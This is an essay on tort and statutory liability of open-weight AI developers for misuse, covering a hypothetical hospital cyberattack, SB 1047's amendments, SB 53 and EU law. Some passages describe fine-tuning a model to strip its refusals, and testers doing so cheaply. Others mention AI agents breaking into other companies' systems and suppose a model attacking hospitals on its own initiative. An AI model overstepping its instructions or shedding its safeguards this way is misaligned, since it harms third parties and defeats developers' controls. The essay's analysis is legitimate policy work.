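Suppose a laboratory in California spends $150 million on computing to train a model and publishes the weights under the MIT licence. A stranger fine-tunes a copy to remove its refusals and posts the result online. A criminal downloads that version and uses it to attack a hospital chain's computers. The attack ruins equipment, injures several patients and causes $600 million of damage. The stranger is anonymous and the criminal has no money, so the hospitals and the patients sue the laboratory.

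No court appears to have held the developer of an open-weight model liable for a stranger's misuse. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) lists the first large group of American injury suits over general-purpose models, and most concern chatbots that the defendants ran themselves. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a federal judge in Florida refused in 2025 to dismiss claims over a teenager's suicide, and the companies agreed to settle in January 2026. *St. Clair v. X.AI* is closer to a case of misuse by a stranger because it concerns sexual images that other people made with the Grok chatbot, but xAI ran the chatbot and could have blocked the requests.

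The hospitals would therefore have to rely on each state's general law of negligence and product liability.

### Duty and the "as is" licence

To win a negligence claim, the hospitals must show that the laboratory owed them a duty of care, that it breached that duty, and that the breach caused damage the law compensates.

American law generally requires people to take reasonable care when their conduct creates a risk of physical harm to others. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, explain that people owe this duty to everyone their conduct foreseeably endangers, with or without a contract. The hospitals can therefore sue even though they never dealt with the laboratory.

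The MIT licence supplies software "as is" and disclaims the author's liability for any damage. A company that downloads the model under those terms and wrecks its own database may have given up its claim against the laboratory. The licence does not protect the laboratory from the hospitals' claims, because the hospitals never downloaded the model or agreed to the terms, and neither the stranger nor the criminal could waive the hospitals' rights.

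Giving a model away doesn't remove the developer's duty of care. Choi (2026), in *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI*, compares the belief that open-source developers are immune to the old doctrine of charitable immunity, which protected charities from negligence suits. Courts have largely abandoned that doctrine, so a charity that runs a free ambulance still has to maintain the brakes.

The laboratory can argue more strongly from the exceptions that judges make to the general duty. Courts have ruled, for example, that car dealers need not check whether a buyer has a driving licence, although some buyers will foreseeably drive badly. States have disagreed about whether gun makers owe a duty to the victims of shootings. But Ramakrishnan cites a 2008 decision in which Florida's Supreme Court held that an organisation storing anthrax had to guard against somebody stealing it and using it to kill.

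If a laboratory can owe strangers a duty not to let a dangerous model be stolen, it should arguably owe them some duty when it deliberately gives the same model to everybody. But unlike anthrax, a general-purpose model has millions of harmless uses, and a judge worried about suppressing them might prefer the comparison with cars. Some states could well allow the hospitals' suit while others dismiss it.

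Liability also depends on the kind of loss, because negligence law protects people's bodies and property much more readily than their income. The injured patients and the owner of the ruined equipment have ordinary claims, while a catering company that lost business because the hospitals closed probably has none. The law is less settled on whether erased files count as damaged property when the machines still work.

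A recent California statute, Assembly Bill 316, bars defendants from escaping liability by arguing that the AI acted autonomously. *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?* (Scarcella and Merken, 2026) discusses it in connection with AI agents that broke into other companies' systems. A laboratory that released the weights could still argue that it could not have foreseen the attack or that somebody else caused it, so the statute would change little if a human criminal chose the target.

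### What reasonable care would have required

To prove a breach, the hospitals would have to identify something the laboratory should have done differently. They might argue that it should have tested the model with its safeguards removed, taken hacking material out of the training data, released the model in stages or kept the weights private.

A well-known formula for deciding whether a precaution was reasonable comes from the American judge Learned Hand. In a slightly modernised form, leaving out a precaution is negligent if:

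cost of the precaution < reduction in the probability of harm × size of the harm

Suppose testing the stripped model and filtering its training data would have cost $3 million and cut the chance of an attack causing $600 million in harm from 2% to 1%. The expected saving is 1% of $600 million, or $6 million, so skipping these steps was careless. Now suppose keeping the weights private would have cut the chance from 2% to 0.5%, an expected saving of $9 million, but cost researchers and businesses $40 million in lost benefits. On those figures, publishing the model was reasonable, but the developer should have tested it and filtered its training data first.

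Juries rarely have such figures and do not have to calculate anything, but the example shows why negligence law need not amount to a ban on open release. Ramakrishnan argues for negligence over stricter rules partly because it lets courts count benefits to people other than the developer, and a free model produces many of those.

Courts also look at what comparable companies do. If most developers of strong open-weight models filter out attack material, as Moonshot did for Kimi K3.1 Pro, a laboratory that does not will need a good explanation. A laboratory that ignored its own published safety policy would look bad to a jury, although ignoring the policy is not automatically negligent.

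Ramakrishnan also proposes letting juries infer carelessness from a model's behaviour alone when the model clearly malfunctions, for instance by encouraging a suicidal teenager. That would not help the hospitals much, because the altered model did what its user asked and the laboratory's original version might have refused.

### Causation and the people in between

The hospitals must next prove that the attack would not have happened, or would have done less damage, if the laboratory had taken care. This is probably the hardest part of their case.

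The hospitals first have to connect the attack to this model. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that a victim of AI-assisted crime may never learn that AI was involved. The laboratory has no logs from a downloaded copy, so the hospitals may have no evidence unless the police seize the criminal's computer.

Even with that evidence, the laboratory can argue that the criminal would otherwise have used another model. If three equally capable open-weight models were already available, the release may have made no difference. The argument is weaker for the first model to reach a dangerous level of ability, and weaker still if the criminal had tried the older models and failed.

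The hospitals must also show that the precaution they say the laboratory should have taken would have prevented the harm. Better-trained refusals would probably not have helped, because the stranger would have removed those too. The hospitals would have a stronger case if they argued that the laboratory should have taken a precaution that survives fine-tuning, such as filtering the training data, or should not have published the weights at all. If they complain that the laboratory did not test the model, they must show that the test results would have led a careful developer to change the model or withhold it.

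Two other people acted between the release and the damage. Courts once held that a criminal's deliberate act usually broke the chain of causation. According to van der Merwe and colleagues, courts now tend to ask whether the defendant could have foreseen the misuse. Under the *Restatement of Torts*, an influential summary of American case law, a crime does not excuse a defendant whose conduct was negligent because it created the risk of that crime.

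Neither person's conduct would surprise a developer. People posted altered versions of Ergo within a day of its release, and AI companies themselves warn about cyberattacks. The hospitals' best evidence that the laboratory foresaw the danger might be its own safety report. A developer that expects to be sued therefore has a reason not to investigate risks or write them down, which Ramakrishnan considers a serious flaw in relying on lawsuits alone.

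A developer is not at fault for every misuse it could have foreseen in general terms. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a model that teaches programming so well that a beginner learns to break into databases and steals cryptocurrency. Holding the developer liable merely for releasing a model that teaches well would discourage useful products. Ramakrishnan also doubts that a developer should be liable when a university carelessly fine-tunes the developer's model for medical diagnosis, unless the developer had reason to expect carelessness.

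Others would go further and exempt the underlying model altogether. According to Ramakrishnan, Andrew Ng, an AI researcher and entrepreneur, thinks liability should attach only to applications built for particular needs. Ramakrishnan calls a complete exemption for misuse indefensible. Ng's rule would be simple to apply, but the hospitals could sue only the criminal and perhaps the stranger, who also had a duty to take care. The laboratory would get the same protection whether it spent months testing the model or released it knowing what it could do.

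### Who pays the $600 million

If the hospitals and patients win, the laboratory may have to pay more than its share of the blame. Suppose a jury assigns 10% of the fault to the laboratory and 90% to the stranger and the criminal together. In California, each responsible defendant may have to pay all of the economic damages, such as medical bills and ruined equipment, but only its own share of non-economic damages, such as pain and suffering. If $560 million of the loss is economic and $40 million is non-economic, the laboratory could owe $564 million. Many other states limit this liability more strictly.

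A laboratory that cannot pay all the damages it owes will go bankrupt, and the victims will not receive the rest. Van der Merwe and colleagues conclude that lawsuits cannot give a company enough incentive to prevent harms when the damages would exceed its total assets. They add that judges sometimes find ways to limit liability for very large losses. The threat of a lawsuit is also a weak deterrent for a small non-profit with few assets, though it may frighten the people who run it.

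### Is a free download a product?

Product liability could make the case easier, because some of its rules do not require proof that the maker was careless. But it applies only to products that somebody sells or distributes commercially.

American courts have not settled whether software is a product. The judge in *Garcia* treated a chatbot as one at an early stage of the case, and a Missouri appeals court did the same for Lyft's ride-hailing app. A California state court decided in 2023 that social media platforms were not products, but allowed negligence claims against them to continue. None of these cases concerned software released for others to run and modify, as open model weights are.

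Releasing weights for free does not by itself rule out product liability. Under the *Restatement*, a company that gives away products to promote another business can count as a commercial distributor, as a shop does when it gives away samples. Ramakrishnan thinks product liability arguably covers a developer that publishes weights for commercial advantage, but almost certainly not one without such a motive. If Amazon's Ergo were a product, Amazon's cloud business would make it hard to call the release non-commercial. A university that published a model purely for research would probably not be subject to product liability, but it would still owe reasonable care.

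Extending these rules to non-commercial releases would create a different problem, because product liability can apply to everyone in the chain of distribution. A hobbyist who put a defective open-weight model into a free app could then be liable along with the laboratory that trained it. Ramakrishnan considers holding the hobbyist liable much less plausible than holding the laboratory liable.

The hospitals would also have to identify a defect. They could argue that a filtered version would have been a safer design at little cost. Moonshot's results with Kimi K3.1 Pro suggest that such a design is possible but only partly effective. The laboratory would reply that the stranger altered the product after it left the laboratory's control. In many states that defence fails if the maker should have expected the alteration, so the two sides would repeat much of their argument about negligence.

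Strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in a town, is even less likely to help plaintiffs. Courts rarely add activities to that category, and they generally apply it to people who use dangerous things rather than people who supply them.

### What SB 1047 would have added

SB 1047 would have put a duty of reasonable care into a California statute and let the state enforce it. Even if the laboratory's model had been large enough for the bill to apply, the duty would have covered only the risk of a "critical harm", and the hospital attack shows how narrow that term was.

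The attack would meet the bill's $500 million damage threshold for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. But under the California Legislature's final text, the model also had to carry out the attack itself or give "precise instructions" for it. If the model had only explained general principles of network security, the attack would not have been a critical harm of this kind. Another category, with the same damage threshold, covered models that acted with little human supervision and did something that would be a serious crime if a human did it. The definition excluded harm done with a covered model and other software together if the model did not materially contribute to the other software's ability to cause the harm.

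The attorney general could seek a penalty even if no critical harm had occurred, as long as a violation had caused injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. If the attack had cost the hospitals only $50 million, the laboratory could still have faced a penalty for releasing a model that carried an unreasonable risk of a much larger attack.

The maximum penalty was 10% of the market price of the computing used to train the model for a first violation, and 30% for later ones. For this laboratory, that is $15 million and $45 million. A developer could therefore estimate its largest penalty before release. The $15 million penalty would have been only 2.5% of the damage in this case.

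On top of the penalty, the attorney general could ask for monetary damages, punitive damages and legal costs from the laboratory, as well as a court order. The bill set no cap on the damages and didn't specify who would receive them. An earlier version was clearer about the recipients. *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the March 2024 text, describes damages for "persons aggrieved" and a power to order the deletion of a model and its weights.

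To decide whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court had to consider how good the developer's safety protocol was, whether the developer had followed it, how it compared with similar developers' protocols, and how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks. None of these factors was conclusive, so even a developer with a thorough protocol could lose.

The final text gave the hospitals and patients no new right to sue, but it did not change their existing rights. They could still have brought the negligence claim described above, and the attorney general could have brought a separate case.

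### Did the bill mostly restate existing law?

The sponsors of SB 1047 defended its liability provisions by arguing that they mostly restated existing law. The sponsors were right about the basic standard. Section 1714 of California's Civil Code, which the Senate committee listed as existing law, makes people responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care. While the bill was pending, an article in Lawfare similarly argued that courts could already hear negligence claims against AI developers without new legislation.

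But SB 1047 would have changed the law in several ways. In a negligence suit, a judge can decide that a developer owes no duty to the victims of someone else's crime. The bill expressly covered harm that a model "materially enabled", so a judge could hardly have dismissed the attorney general's case for that reason. The state could also have acted on an imminent threat, whereas a negligence claim normally requires an injury.

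The bill's ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm was stricter than its duty of care, because it made no exception for a developer that tested carefully but missed the danger. A court might have interpreted the ban as requiring only reasonable care, since whether a risk is unreasonable depends partly on what precautions are possible, but developers could not have counted on that.

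SB 1047 would have made private suits easier too. California courts presume negligence when someone breaks a safety law and causes the kind of harm the law was meant to prevent to the kind of person it was meant to protect. If the laboratory had skipped the required tests, the hospitals could have relied on that presumption, though they would still have had to prove causation. The sponsors' claim is therefore fair about the standard of care, but not about the penalties, the attorney general's powers or the accompanying detailed duties.

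### SB 53 leaves the damage to ordinary law

California's next bill dropped this approach. When Senator Scott Wiener expanded SB 53 in July 2025, his announcement ended with the words "No liability", according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* (2025). Both the bill and the enacted law instead tied penalties to transparency and reporting.

Under SB 53, a large frontier developer can face a penalty for failing to publish a required document, making a false statement about catastrophic risk, failing to report a serious incident or not following its own published framework. Suppose such a developer publishes an honest report that its model could help attackers once somebody removes the safeguards, and follows its framework. It has complied with SB 53, and a later attack does not change that. It could face a penalty for hiding the test results even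 if no attack took place.

SB 53 does not protect the laboratory from the hospitals' negligence suit either. A missing report might damage the laboratory's credibility, but the hospitals would struggle to show that the missing report caused the attack.

Illinois followed California in July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 (WTOP News, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, 2026). CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill* reports that legislators added an amendment stating that the bill does not let private citizens sue. The state's attorney general can seek up to $3 million per violation. Neither state's law makes a developer compensate people harmed by criminals who used its model.

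### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, Directive 2024/2853, treats software, including AI, as a product, while American courts are still debating the question. The directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, and each member state has to write it into national law. Ergo and Kimi K3.1 Pro both came out before that date. The 1985 directive continues to apply to products already on the market by then, and lawyers have long disagreed about whether it covers software.

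Under the new directive, an injured person has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not carelessness. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and in technically complex cases they can presume a defect or a causal link if the claimant shows that it is likely. A manufacturer cannot use a contract or licence to exclude its liability to an injured person.

The directive does not apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, so it does not cover a volunteer who posts a model on Hugging Face for free. Under one of its recitals, supplying software is commercial if it is done in exchange for a price, or for personal data used for more than improving security or compatibility. A company that publishes weights to attract customers to its cloud service is harder to classify. The exclusion depends on the circumstances of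 supply as well as the licence, so the company could not rely on an MIT licence alone.

If a business builds a volunteer's model into a product it sells, the business, not the volunteer, is liable for defects in the model. This is sensible because the business earns the money and can test what it sells.

If the hospital attack happened in Europe, the injured patients could sue under the directive but the hospital company could not, because only natural persons can claim. The directive also excludes property used exclusively for professional purposes, such as hospital scanners. Claimants would therefore have to recover most of the $600 million, if at all, under each country's ordinary rules on fault.

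The patients would still have to show that the laboratory's model was defective. A person who substantially modifies a product and then puts it on the market counts as its manufacturer, so *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) describes product liability as a remedy against those who deploy modified models. The patients could use this remedy against a company that sold a service based on the altered copy, but not against the stranger, who gave the copy away outside any business.

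The patients could still sue the laboratory if its release was commercial. The laboratory could argue that the defect probably did not exist when it published the model, because the refusals still worked. The patients would answer that the weights were unsafe from the start because anybody could remove their safeguards cheaply. Under the directive, a criminal's involvement does not reduce a manufacturer's liability for a defective product, so the outcome depends largely on which description of the defect a court accepts.

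In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims based on fault. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had caused an AI system's harmful output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it expected no agreement. The directive would have made causation easier to prove in some cases, but it would not have created a duty of care towards the hospitals where national law had none.

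### American proposals and the same case

Several American proposals would change the hospitals' chances, in opposite directions.

| Proposal | Status in early December 2026 | Likely effect on the hospitals' claim |
|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act | Introduced in the US Senate in 2025, not passed | Helps, by creating a federal product claim |
| Senator Blackburn's draft | Discussion draft, not law | Helps through similar product claims |
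| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft, not law | Probably little, because a human planned the attack |
| Illinois SB 3444 | In a Senate subcommittee in April, not enacted | None at $600 million, but could block a claim above $1 billion |

Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. It would classify AI systems as products and let injured people sue developers in federal court over defective design or inadequate warnings. The hospitals would no longer have to persuade a state judge that software is a product. They would still have to prove a defect and show that it caused the attack, and the laboratory's main defence would still be that the stranger altered the model. The bill would also make deployers who substantially modify a system liable in some circumstances, and these deployers could include a company that sold the altered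 version.

Republican Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft, a much larger package, includes similar product claims and a duty of care to prevent foreseeable harm to users. The hospitals did not use the model, so the product claims would matter more to them than that duty.

As Hashim, Irwin and Ford describe it, the SAFE AI Act draft would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. That fits a model that breaks into a hospital on its own initiative while doing another task, but it fits the present case poorly, because the criminal intended the attack and the model followed instructions. If the criminal had asked the model to attack one bank and the model had gone on to attack the hospitals unprompted, the developer might be liable, unless the final wording excludes altered copies.

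Illinois SB 3444 would instead shield frontier developers from liability for critical harms, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status for SB 3444* (2026). To qualify, a developer must not have caused the harm intentionally or recklessly and must have published a safety protocol and a transparency report. Agreeing to follow the EU's safety requirements, or making a suitable agreement with a federal agency, would also count as meeting these conditions.

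*It's just a bill* (Miller, 2026) quotes a report that the bill defined critical harm as death or serious injury to at least 100 people or at least $1 billion in property damage, and that OpenAI supported it. Under these thresholds, a merely careless laboratory would have no shield against the hospitals' $600 million claim, but it could have one if the same attack destroyed $1.2 billion of property. The shield would therefore remove the threat of a lawsuit only where the victims' losses were greatest.

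Developers should arguably be protected from unlimited losses that no insurer would cover, but a cap on damages would do that without leaving the victims of the largest disasters with nothing. Experts told Fortune (2026) that SB 3444 was unlikely to pass. Anthropic backed a rival Illinois bill, SB 3261, which would have made developers liable for certain harms to children. In July, Illinois enacted SB 315 instead.

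### Shields that depend on openness or testing

Other proposals would protect developers who meet certain conditions. In comments to a US government agency, the advocacy group Public Knowledge (2024) proposed a safe harbour for open foundation models based on testing and certification. According to ITIF's *Public Interest Group Offers New Liability Regime for Closed AI Foundation Models* (2024), the group also wanted developers of closed models to bear greater responsibilities than developers of open ones. Other organisations, including the think tank R Street, asked the agency to treat open and closed models alike.

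*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes legal protection for any developer that joins an approved private oversight scheme, whether its models are open or closed. The full version would block tort claims over a user's misuse of a model, but not claims under other statutes or claims over harm from the developer's own use of a model. A weaker version would create a presumption in the developer's favour that a claimant could overturn with evidence.

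A legislature could combine these ideas into tiers. It might exempt individuals who publish small models without a commercial purpose, give certified developers of large open-weight models the presumption, and leave everyone else to ordinary negligence law. A developer that concealed test results showing its model could run attacks on hospitals would get no protection in any tier.

In the hospital case, a full shield would end the suit against a certified laboratory before anyone examined what the laboratory knew. With the presumption, the hospitals could still win by proving, for example, that the certifier never tested the model with its safeguards removed. The presumption also encourages developers to look for dangerous abilities and record what they find, whereas the fear of ordinary lawsuits can discourage them from doing so. Its value would depend on the tests, because a certificate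 based only on the original model's refusals would provide almost no information about the version that the criminal used.

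## Did SB 1047 target open source?

California's SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest models, open or closed, to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, said he supported open source, while the AI researcher Andrew Ng called the bill an attack on it. The two sides often described different drafts, and they meant different things by "target".

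### Four meanings of "target"

A law can target open-source developers in at least four ways, and each needs different evidence:

- The text names open models and gives them extra duties. Anyone can check this by reading the bill.
- The duties assume that the developer still controls the model. The evidence would be a duty that a company can perform on its own servers but a publisher of weights cannot, with no exception for what is impossible.
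- The burden falls more heavily on open release, although the wording is the same for everybody. To show this, a critic would have to compare an open and a closed developer with equally capable models and find that the open one has to do more or give up more.
- The authors want to suppress open release. Statements or private messages could show this, and so could amendments that hurt open developers when milder wording would have worked as well.

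Evidence that a law targets open source in one sense may not show that it does so in another. For example, a ban on releasing any model that its developer can't recall would end open release without mentioning it, while the EU AI Act mentions open-source models in order to exempt some of them.

### What the bill named and what its authors wanted

SB 1047, as introduced on 7 February 2024, defined an "open-source artificial intelligence model" but attached no duties to the term. The term appeared only in the list of tasks for an advisory committee, which would write testing guidelines for harmless open-source models and suggest incentives, such as tax credits, for developers of smaller ones. The final text dropped the committee and gave the open-source community a seat on the board overseeing the bill. Ben Brooks, then head of public policy at Stability AI, which publishes image models, opposed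 the bill but conceded in *California's AI Reforms Scare All Developers, Not Just Big Tech* (2024) that nothing in it expressly prohibited open technology.

Intent is harder to judge. Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models* reports that Wiener told a sceptical audience at the start-up accelerator Y Combinator in July 2024, "My goal is not to shut down open source." This is weak evidence, because a politician facing critics would say that in any case. The amendments are better evidence, because most of those that specifically affected open developers reduced their duties. Some amendments, such as compulsory outside audits, made the bill stricter, but they applied equally to closed models.

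Some supporters were willing to see the bill stop an open release. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund was a co-sponsor, one of the outside groups that promoted the bill. Its head, Dan Hendrycks, put the chance that powerful AI will threaten human existence at 80%, according to Understanding AI. Anyone who believes that has good reason to keep such models off the internet. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who defended the bill, told the site that if SB 1047 stopped companies such as Meta, "that's a sign that they should have been stopped." Both positions are about models that could cause a catastrophe, and they do not show that Wiener or the legislature wanted to suppress open release in general.

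### Seven months of amendments

Legislators amended SB 1047 ten times between March and August 2024, according to the dates in the California Legislature's *California Senate Bill SB1047 Compare Versions* (2024). The table tracks the provisions that mattered most to open developers.

| | February | 5 June | Assembly committee, 18 June | Final text, August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New models covered | Over 10^26 operations, or similar performance | Over 10^26 operations and over $100 million | Same | Same |
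| Safety determination before training | Required | Optional, to obtain an exemption | Abolished | None |
| Statements under penalty of perjury | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Full shutdown | Copies in the possession of "a person" | Copies held by the developer or a cluster operator, except openly licensed ones | Derivatives the developer controls | Models and derivatives the developer controls |
| When a fine-tuner takes over responsibility | Never | Above 25% of the original compute | From 3 × 10^25 operations | From 3 × 10^25 operations, if the cost exceeds $10 million |
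| Standard for judging safety | "Reasonably exclude the possibility" of danger | Reasonable assurance | Reasonable assurance | Reasonable care |

The similar-performance clause could eventually have covered small developers. It applied to any model that could be expected to score about as well as one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. As training methods improved, reaching that score would have cost less and less. The February draft had no minimum cost, so a company spending $5 million on a model in 2028 might have had the same duties as Google.

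The 5 June version of the California Legislature's *California Senate Bill SB1047* (2024) replaced that clause with the $100 million test. Mowshowitz was dismayed, pointing out in *SB 1047 Is Weakened* that the old wording would have covered more models over time, whereas the new wording would cover fewer as computing became cheaper. The change gave critics who feared for start-ups their most important concession almost three months before the final vote.

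Under the February draft, a developer had to decide before training a model whether it could reasonably exclude the possibility that the model would have a "hazardous capability", including one that outside experts might bring out by fine-tuning. A developer that could not make this determination could still train the model if it adopted a safety protocol and other safeguards, unless an unreasonable risk remained. The California Chamber of Commerce was therefore partly wrong when it complained that developers could not test a model without training it, and could not train it without a determination that depended on tests.

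The timing was still strange, and the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill with proposed amendments, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), called it confusing. The committee removed the determination, which legislators had already turned into an optional exemption. This also hurt open developers, because the exemption would have freed models clearly behind the frontier from most of the bill's duties.

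The complaint about a kill switch also had a basis in the bill's text. The February draft defined a full shutdown as stopping a model and all its copies and derivatives on every computer "within custody, control, or possession of a person". Read literally, "a person" could be anyone who had downloaded the model. Mowshowitz thought the drafters had always meant only the developer's own copies. That is plausible, but the California Senate Judiciary Committee used the words "kill switch" to describe the requirement in April.

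The June version of the bill exempted copies supplied under a licence that the parties had not negotiated separately, which describes every standard open-source licence. The Chamber of Commerce found the exemption hard to interpret. Two weeks later, the Assembly committee replaced it with a simpler rule that covered only derivatives (including unmodified copies) that the developer controlled. The committee wrote that the open-source community could "rest easy".

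Responsibility for fine-tuned copies was the hardest problem to fix. The February version required developers to adopt reasonable safeguards to prevent anyone from creating a derivative that caused a critical harm, however much that person had changed the model. The June version ended the original developer's responsibility once someone fine-tuned the model with more than 25% of the original compute. The committee replaced this percentage with a fixed number of operations, but doubted that any developer could guarantee a model's safety when others could fine-tune it up to such a high limit. It cited OpenAI's statement that a model's behaviour begins to change after 50 to 100 training examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens. According to leaked figures, GPT-4's original training used 13 trillion tokens, about 65 million times as many.

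The committee's solution let a new state agency adjust the fine-tuning threshold starting in 2027. The agency could then have lowered the threshold enough to cover small teams. The August amendments removed this risk by setting a $10 million minimum that no agency could change.

Those amendments also replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care", so a developer no longer had to provide assurance about the result. Nathan Calvin, senior policy counsel at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, explained in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that models can behave unexpectedly and nobody can foresee every harm. The amendments also changed the wording from harm that a model "enabled" to harm it "materially enabled". As an example, Calvin said the original developer would not be responsible if a criminal could just as easily have built a dangerous model from scratch.

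### The critics' arguments and the replies

Ng's main objection was that lawmakers should regulate applications of AI rather than the technology. He also argued in *California’s Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk* that nobody could know how to comply. Leading researchers disagreed about what harms models might enable and which protections were appropriate, yet a developer would have to make formal statements about both. Years later, a prosecutor might persuade a jury that precautions everyone had thought adequate were unreasonable. Ng expected some teams to hire lawyers and others to stop releasing advanced models.

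In *Guide to SB 1047*, Mowshowitz replied that reasonable care, the ordinary negligence standard, does not require anyone to prove that a product is safe. The alternatives would be a government checklist or liability for every harm regardless of care, which developers would like less. This is a good defence, but it doesn't fully answer Ng. Courts have more than a century of cases about careful driving but none about publishing the weights of a frontier model, so the first few developers would have had little guidance.

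Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research company Answer.AI, objected to regulating the release of models at all. Howard's *What policy makers need to know about AI* (2024) distinguishes releasing a model, which means giving others its weights and code, from deploying it in a working system. Weights are a list of numbers that do nothing until somebody runs them, so Howard wanted the law to cover only deployed systems, including those used inside the company that trained them. Closed companies deploy their models but rarely release them, so a law aimed at release would mostly not affect them.

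Howard also showed that changing a model takes little work. The developers of Dolphin fine-tuned Qwen 2 72B, a Chinese model, for about 0.03% of its original training time. This changed the model's description of Taiwan from a place that had never been a country to a sovereign state with a disputed status. If Qwen had been large enough for the bill to cover, its Chinese developer would have remained responsible for Dolphin under the 25% rule. As this example illustrates, people often have good reasons to remove behavior that a developer trained into a model.

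The weakness in Howard's proposal is that a criminal who deploys a downloaded model is already breaking the law and won't submit the system for testing. Regulating deployment works well for banks and hospitals, but supporters of SB 1047 worried about people who would ignore any deployment rule, so they wanted a check before the weights became public.

Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, argued in Fortune in August 2024 that the bill would punish developers for misuse they could not predict. She also wrote that programmers would hesitate to build on a model that a kill switch might one day turn off. This point was out of date, because two months earlier the bill had dropped its requirement that developers shut down other people's copies. She added that universities would suffer because they depend on open models, but that depends on whether companies would have stopped releasing large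 models.

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) campaigned against SB 1047 as a threat to small technology companies. Mowshowitz called this nonsense because start-ups below the bill's spending thresholds had no duties as developers. He accused a16z and Meta of deliberately spreading false claims. As evidence of the confusion, he cited an informal survey in which only about a quarter of people were confident that officials could not lower the $100 million threshold. The survey shows that many people were misinformed, but not that anyone lied to them.

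A16z's argument is stronger as a claim about indirect harm to start-ups. Many start-ups build on free models they could never afford to train. Lina Khan, then chair of the Federal Trade Commission, told the Y Combinator audience that open-weight models let more small companies bring ideas to market. If SB 1047 had led Meta to keep its best models private, those companies would have lost access to the models even though the bill placed no duties on them. Mowshowitz accepted that start-ups and academics could suffer in this way, but thought they would only if releasing a model was too dangerous to be reasonable.

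Brooks wrote on 23 August, after the main amendments. He argued that a publisher of weights could not prevent others from misusing or modifying a model. The final text mostly resolved this problem by limiting the relevant security duty to derivatives the developer controlled. Brooks also wrote that developers would have to guarantee that nobody could misuse a model, even after someone spent $10 million modifying it. No version required a guarantee, and the June text expressly said that reasonable assurance did not mean full certainty.

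Brooks had a better objection to the bill's attribution duty. Before releasing a model, a developer had to take reasonable care to ensure that the actions of the model and its derivatives, and any critical harm they caused, could be traced back to the model or derivative responsible. This duty covered even copies the developer did not control. Brooks compared it to asking a paper company to monitor what its customers write. A company that runs a model on its own servers can keep logs, but one that publishes the weights can at most build in a hidden mark, which a hostile user may remove. The duty applied only "to the extent reasonably possible", so it would not have banned open release, but it is the clearest case where the final bill was still written as if developers controlled their models after release.

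### The main claims against the text

| Claim | Who made it | Version it fits | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small start-ups are liable | a16z; Ng, for small teams that fine-tune | February for future cheap models; June and July for fine-tuners | No developer duties below $100 million for new models or $10 million for fine-tuning |
| Downloaded models need a kill switch | Li, Chamber of Commerce | A literal reading of the February text | Shutdown only of copies the developer controls |
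| Developers face prison | Ng | Drafts before August, but only for deliberate lies | No perjury clause or new crime |
| Developers must guarantee that nobody misuses a model | Brooks | None | Reasonable care |
| Developers must trace what other people's copies do | Brooks | All, in a softened form | Reasonable care, as far as reasonably possible |
| The original developer answers for cheap fine-tunes | Howard | All, in substance | Broadly true, subject to reasonable care and a drafting gap |
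| Meta could not safely release its next model | Critics cited by Understanding AI | Any version that covered the model | Depends on the model's abilities and a court's view of reasonable care |

The claim about prison came from a real clause that critics often described badly. Senior officers had to certify compliance under penalty of perjury, which can bring up to four years in prison in California. Perjury requires stating something one knows is false, so an engineer who honestly misjudged a model's abilities would not have committed it. Ng himself noted that relying on expert advice could help show that a developer had no intent to lie. The August amendments removed the clause, though Calvin noted that existing law on submitting false documents to public agencies would still have applied.

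### Could Meta have released its next model?

Llama 3.1 405B was well below SB 1047's compute threshold, but Understanding AI thought Meta's next generation might exceed it. Suppose Meta had trained a successor with 2 × 10^26 operations, using $278 million of computing, and the model refused to help with cyberattacks. Suppose also that after Meta's testers spent $5,000 on fine-tuning, it stopped refusing and gave a moderately skilled attacker useful help in attacking a power grid.

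Meta arguably could not safely publish this model, because the bill banned releases that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, including through derivatives. Meta knows that strangers will remove the model's refusals, because its own testers have done so. The penalty for a first violation could reach about $28 million, on top of any damages.

Meta might argue that the model's benefits outweigh the danger, since network defenders can use the same skills to find weaknesses first. Understanding AI compared such a model to a truck, which nobody would ban even though a terrorist can fill one with explosives. The site was not sure a court would accept that comparison. Large companies' lawyers tend to be cautious when one possible reading of a bill would be very expensive, and here the cautious choice was to keep the weights private.

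Two details of the final text make this argument stronger than most critics realised. A court judging whether Meta had taken reasonable care would have compared its safety protocol with those of developers of "comparably powerful models". If most of those developers ran closed services, their protocols could include account bans and live monitoring, which Meta could not apply to downloaded copies of its model. The bill also excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could get from sources other than covered models. Meta could not have used that exclusion merely because a rival's large open-weight model gave the same instructions.

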